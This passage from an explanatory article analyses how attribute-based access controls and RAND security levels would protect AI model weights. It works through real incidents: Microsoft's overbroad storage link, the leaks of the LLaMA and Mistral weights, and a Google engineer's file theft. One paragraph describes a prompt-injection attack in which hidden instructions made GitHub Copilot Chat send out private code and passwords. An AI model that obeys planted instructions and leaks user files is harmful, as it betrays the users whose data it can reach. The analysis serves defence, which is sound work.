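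A developer could use ABAC throughout the company without disclosing it. RAND accepts that companies have security information they can't responsibly publish, and an attacker could use a list of the exact attributes in an access rule to learn which ones to forge. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many developers probably already have the measures for security levels 1 and 2, which include role-based control, but this is a judgment rather than a survey result.

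A developer could still disclose some facts at little risk: how many people can copy its most sensitive weights, whether any employee can read them directly, and how often someone reviews the list of people with access. These facts would help outsiders judge how much a security commitment means, and they wouldn't help a thief get past any particular check.

### An accidental exposure at Microsoft

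RAND cites a 2023 case as one example of badly configured storage. Microsoft's AI researchers exposed 38 terabytes of private data when they posted a signed link on GitHub to share some open-source models. The link opened the entire storage account, which included backups of two employees' computers with passwords and more than 30,000 internal messages. It also let visitors change and delete files, and was valid until 2051.

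The link used an account shared access signature, which Azure accepts without evaluating role conditions. A rule comparing each visitor's clearance with the file's label would therefore not have applied, though it would otherwise have refused everyone outside the company. For the rule to work, the developer would have had to turn off such links for the account.

An earlier check on copying might also have helped. If the backups had labels, the fictional developer's copying rule would have stopped the backup program from putting employees' private files in a less restricted account meant for public models.

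### Weights that leaked from approved users

RAND counts two leaked models among the most capable of their time, and both leaked after their developers had shared them outside the company. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and a copy appeared on public file-sharing networks about a week later. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of the company's models.

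Stricter tests of the recipients' attributes might have reduced the number of copies. They would not have stopped an approved recipient from sharing one, because no enforcement point controlled what recipients did with their copies. A more useful rule would restrict the permitted operations, letting outside researchers query a model but not read its weights, so that they have no file to leak. RAND's benchmark for security level 3 similarly bars third-party services from accessing the weights. However, outsiders could then no longer study or modify the model freely, which was a large part of Meta's reason for sharing it.

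### The insider who passes every test

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a February 2025 US indictment of Linwei Ding as an example of the risk from former employees. Ding, a Google engineer, took more than a thousand files about the company's AI computing systems while setting up his own business. He copied text from internal files into a notes program on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal account. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

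| Possible rule | Would it have stopped him? |
|---|---|
| Sufficient clearance | No, if his job required access to the files |
| Membership of the file's project | Only for files outside his own work |
| A compliant device | No, he used a company laptop |
| The company's network | No, he uploaded the files from inside it |
| A risk score that rises with the number of files read | Probably not, because he spread the copying over about a year, or roughly four files each working day |
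| No uploads of labelled files to personal accounts | Only if the label had carried over to the notes and PDFs |

The last rule is the most promising, but ordinary file tags would probably have disappeared when he pasted the text into a new document. Keeping them would require the kernel-level tracking that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reserve for security level 4.

Stealing weights this way would be much harder, because a terabyte is too large to paste into a notes program and a limit on outgoing data applies equally to thieves with authorized access. This is a good reason to protect weights with RAND's output limits as well as attributes. Those limits offer little protection for training recipes and other short secrets.

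An AI agent with access to private files can be made to leak them, as an insider might. In 2025 researchers showed that hidden instructions could make GitHub's Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, send out source code and passwords from a user's private files. Limiting the assistant to its user's permissions would not have blocked any of its requests, because the user was entitled to read those files. Restricting the assistant to one folder for the task would have reduced the loss, and blocking its connections to outside addresses could have prevented it.

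RAND's other recommendations on insider threats rely on people. Its 2024 report cites a US Department of Defense finding that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, someone had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Staff therefore need an easy way to report such behaviour. RAND also recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each copy of the full weights.

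A simple estimate shows the value of requiring a second approver and keeping the access list short. Suppose each person with access has an independent 1% chance of being willing to steal the weights.

| People with access | Chance that at least one is willing | Chance that at least two are willing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |

If one person can copy the weights alone, cutting the list from 100 people to 20 reduces the risk from 63% to 18%. Requiring two people reduces it to 1.7%. The real two-person figure would be higher, because a thief who needs a partner will look for one and a busy colleague may approve a request without reading it.
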